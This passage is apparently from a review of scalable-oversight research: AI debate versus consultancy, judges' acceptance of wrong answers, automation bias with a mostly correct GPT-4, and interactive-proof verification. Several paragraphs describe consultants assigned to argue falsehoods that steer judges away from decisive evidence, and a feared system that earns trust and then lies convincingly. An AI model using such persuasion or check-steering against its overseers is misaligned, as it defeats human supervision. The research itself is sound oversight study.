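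Judges resisted wrong consultants more than right ones, but not by much. They accepted 84% of the correct answers that consultants defended and 63% of the wrong ones. With the human consultants of 2023, judges had accepted about 40% of the wrong answers.

Mainstream judges and sceptics differed mainly in how often they believed consultants who were wrong. Mainstream judges accepted 71% of wrong answers and sceptics 53%, while both groups accepted more than 80% of correct ones. Perhaps people who doubt official advice also doubt a chatbot, which would help them here because half of the consultants were misleading them. The same distrust would make them less accurate with a consultant who was usually right.

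The evidence for this contrast is weak. In a model with a separate baseline for each participant, the groups did not differ significantly in how much debate helped them (p = 0.13). Mainstream judges also happened to get slightly more wrong consultants (119) than right ones (108). Weighting the two kinds equally would put these judges' accuracy after consultancy at about 57%.

Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. They went from wrong to right in about 15% of sessions in both formats. The opponent in a debate therefore helped these judges by defending correct answers they already held. Judges who start at 50% on a story they haven't read have little opportunity to show this benefit.

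### Confidence before and after

Prior confidence protected judges less than one might expect. Among judges who started with the right answer and rated their confidence above 70, 26.7% switched to a wrong answer after consultancy and 13.1% after debate. Among those who started with the right answer but with confidence below 40, the figures were 40.7% and 11.8%. Confident judges who started with the wrong answer corrected themselves more often after consultancy (41.9%) than after debate (33.3%), but the difference was not significant.

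Consultancy also tended to make people more confident in wrong answers. Mainstream judges who began and ended with the wrong answer raised their confidence by 20 points in consultancies and about 10 in debates. Final confidence matched accuracy better after debate, with an average Brier score of 0.231, than after consultancy, with 0.335 (lower is better). Always reporting 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the consultancy average and only slightly worse than the debate average.

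The Brier scores should be read with some caution, because participants apparently didn't use the confidence scale as a probability. Anyone who thinks their answer is only 30% likely to be correct should choose the other one, yet the researchers found enough ratings below 40 to treat them as a separate group. Comparing the two formats is still reasonable, since both used the same scale.

### Climate claims and artificial judges

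The NeurIPS 2025 version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgements of claims about climate change. It reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate claims. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate was presumably closer to 4. Debate's advantage therefore extends to a second disputed subject, but it is small enough there that the selection of judges could affect it considerably.

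The researchers also tested whether language models could stand in for judges with opinions. They gave GPT-4o a persona for each human judge, with the same age, education, politics and views on the virus, and had it judge the COVID-19 claims. Every kind of judge they tried was more accurate after debate than after consultancy. With personas, GPT-4o was right after 78.5% of debates if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.7% after debate and 19 points lower after consultancy, close to guessing.

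The paper suggests that models with personas could be useful supervisors, but a persona that judges more accurately than the person it imitates is a doubtful imitation. After debates, the personas reached the same verdict as their human counterparts 66.1% of the time. Two judges with accuracies of 78% and 70% would agree on about 61% of claims even if their mistakes were independent, so the personas captured little of what led a particular person to make mistakes. GPT-4o may also have known many of the answers, because its training ended well after most of the research on COVID-19 appeared. That would make it a poor model of someone who doesn't know them.

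### An adviser known to be mostly correct

In all of these consultancies, the adviser was wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues wanted to know what happens when people have reason to trust the adviser. They truthfully told participants that the AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

Recchia and colleagues were concerned about two well-studied biases. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Knowing the answer of a system with a good record can trigger both, because that answer becomes the belief that later evidence has to overturn. They point out that this could affect the most important judgements. An evaluator deciding whether a highly capable system is also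 trustworthy may carry over an impression of competence from everything else the system does well.

In the first of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people recruited through Prolific answered difficult two-option questions with help from the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The model got 75% of these questions right when asked directly. Participants gave a probability for each answer, talked freely with the model, and gave their probabilities again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, an arrangement close to double consultancy. The researchers had predicted that people with access to the model would do better than the model alone, and that reading both sets of arguments would help them further.

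Showing both arguments brought no overall advantage, but it did make participants more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong. When an adviser is right three times out of four, a small decline on the questions it gets right can cancel such a gain. In a hypothetical case, a 12-point improvement on the wrong quarter of the questions would add only three points to overall accuracy, and a four-point decline on the other three quarters would cancel it. A supervisor who needs to find a system's mistakes would still want to see both arguments, though this might not help one who only needs as many correct answers as possible.

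The second experiment gave people long answers written by the same model and let them search the internet to verify the claims. One group also received research guidance from the model, meant to help them evaluate its answers. The guidance gave no overall advantage either. In both groups, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, including the wrong ones.

That finding casts doubt on the common advice to check what a chatbot says. Someone who starts with a specific claim and searches for support will usually find something that resembles it, and may never look for the alternative. The finding also shows that access to independent evidence is not enough to remove the adviser's influence. The mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment had no such access, and consultancy similarly made them surer of wrong answers.

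### A second look at an encouraging result

Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people chatting with an unreliable model did better than either the people or the model alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, which seemed like an early form of real supervision. The study used QuALITY stories and exam questions from MMLU, and Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the MMLU data.

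On the exam questions, participants were significantly less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model, and the same pattern appeared in a replication. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants may have simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer if they didn't.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 55%, while a model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the others, they will be right 82% of the time, more often than either alone, without having judged any arguments. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the same strategy scores 97%. The advantage over the model shrinks from twelve points to two because the model now gets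 very few of the questions the person knows wrong.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People probably asked more follow-up questions when an exam question was hard, and they would have done worse on hard questions anyway. But the main worry holds even if cross-examination helped somewhat, because a method that relies on people knowing things the model doesn't will stop working on the systems that scalable oversight is meant for.

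The same doubt applies outside AI debate. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI systems did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI system was better alone, the combination usually did worse than the system. The result of Recchia and colleagues' first experiment should therefore be compared with the model's own 75%, not with 50%.

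### What each kind of experiment can predict

To observe 100 errors, researchers need about 200 sessions if the adviser is right half the time, but about 1,000 if it is right 90% of the time.

Testing a consultant that is right half the time is much less useful for predicting how often people will accept mistakes in ordinary use. If the COVID-19 judges' acceptance rates stayed the same, debate's lead over consultancy would disappear once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. But people who learned that the consultant was usually right would accept its answers more often, including the few that were wrong.

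A trusted adviser's mistakes would also differ from assigned ones. A model that reaches a wrong answer by itself defends it the same way it defends its correct answers, and Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when the model had chosen the wrong answer itself than when it had been assigned one. Results from 50/50 consultancy may therefore understate how convincing a trusted adviser's honest mistakes are.

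Experiments with a mostly correct adviser have the opposite limitation. The system that Recchia and colleagues used made errors without trying to deceive anyone, so the results don't show how people would fare against one that hid evidence on purpose. Safety researchers worry about a combination of the two designs, in which a system earns people's trust by being right and then argues competently for a falsehood. Researchers could study this by truthfully telling judges that the adviser is right nine times out of ten and having it lie convincingly the rest of the time, but this would take a great many sessions.

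### Accepting an answer only after checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the person a single adviser, as in consultancy and ordinary chatbot use, but changes the rule for believing the adviser. The idea comes from interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying.

The claim under review stays fixed. In each round the person chooses something to check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim only when the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or if the rounds run out first. Explanations, however persuasive, can help the person decide what to check next but don't count towards acceptance.

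A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim no matter what the model answers. The paper's example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. If the organiser checks one of the schedule's J requirements, chosen at random, against fixed records, a faulty schedule will fail with a probability of at least 1/J. If the choice weren't random, the model could steer the conversation away from the fault, much as dishonest consultants steered judges away from the decisive passage of a story.

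How much this helps depends on the strength of each check. If a schedule fails one of its 20 requirements, it takes 59 random checks to bring the chance of accepting it below 5%, so the organiser would do better to go through the whole list. Other tests are far stronger. Freivalds' method tests a claimed product of two matrices by applying both sides to a random vector, and it misses a wrong product at most half the time. A wrong product therefore has at most about a 3% chance of passing five such tests.

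Longer reviews also reject more true claims, since the model may answer badly or the person may make a mistake. If each check goes correctly 98% of the time, a true claim passes five checks about 90% of the time but passes 59 only about 30% of the time. The paper calculates which review lengths keep both kinds of error within chosen limits, allowing for the fact that people tire and that larger checks are harder to carry out.

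Its guarantees hold only where someone can supply the error rates. That is feasible for schedules and matrices, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a claim about masks or antibodies. A judge could read an article that the consultant cites, but the consultant chose it, and nobody knows how often the judge would still accept a false claim after reading it. The paper's tests on difficult exam questions used a second language model in place of the person. The verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that the prover was told to defend. When the prover gave its own answers, those accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.
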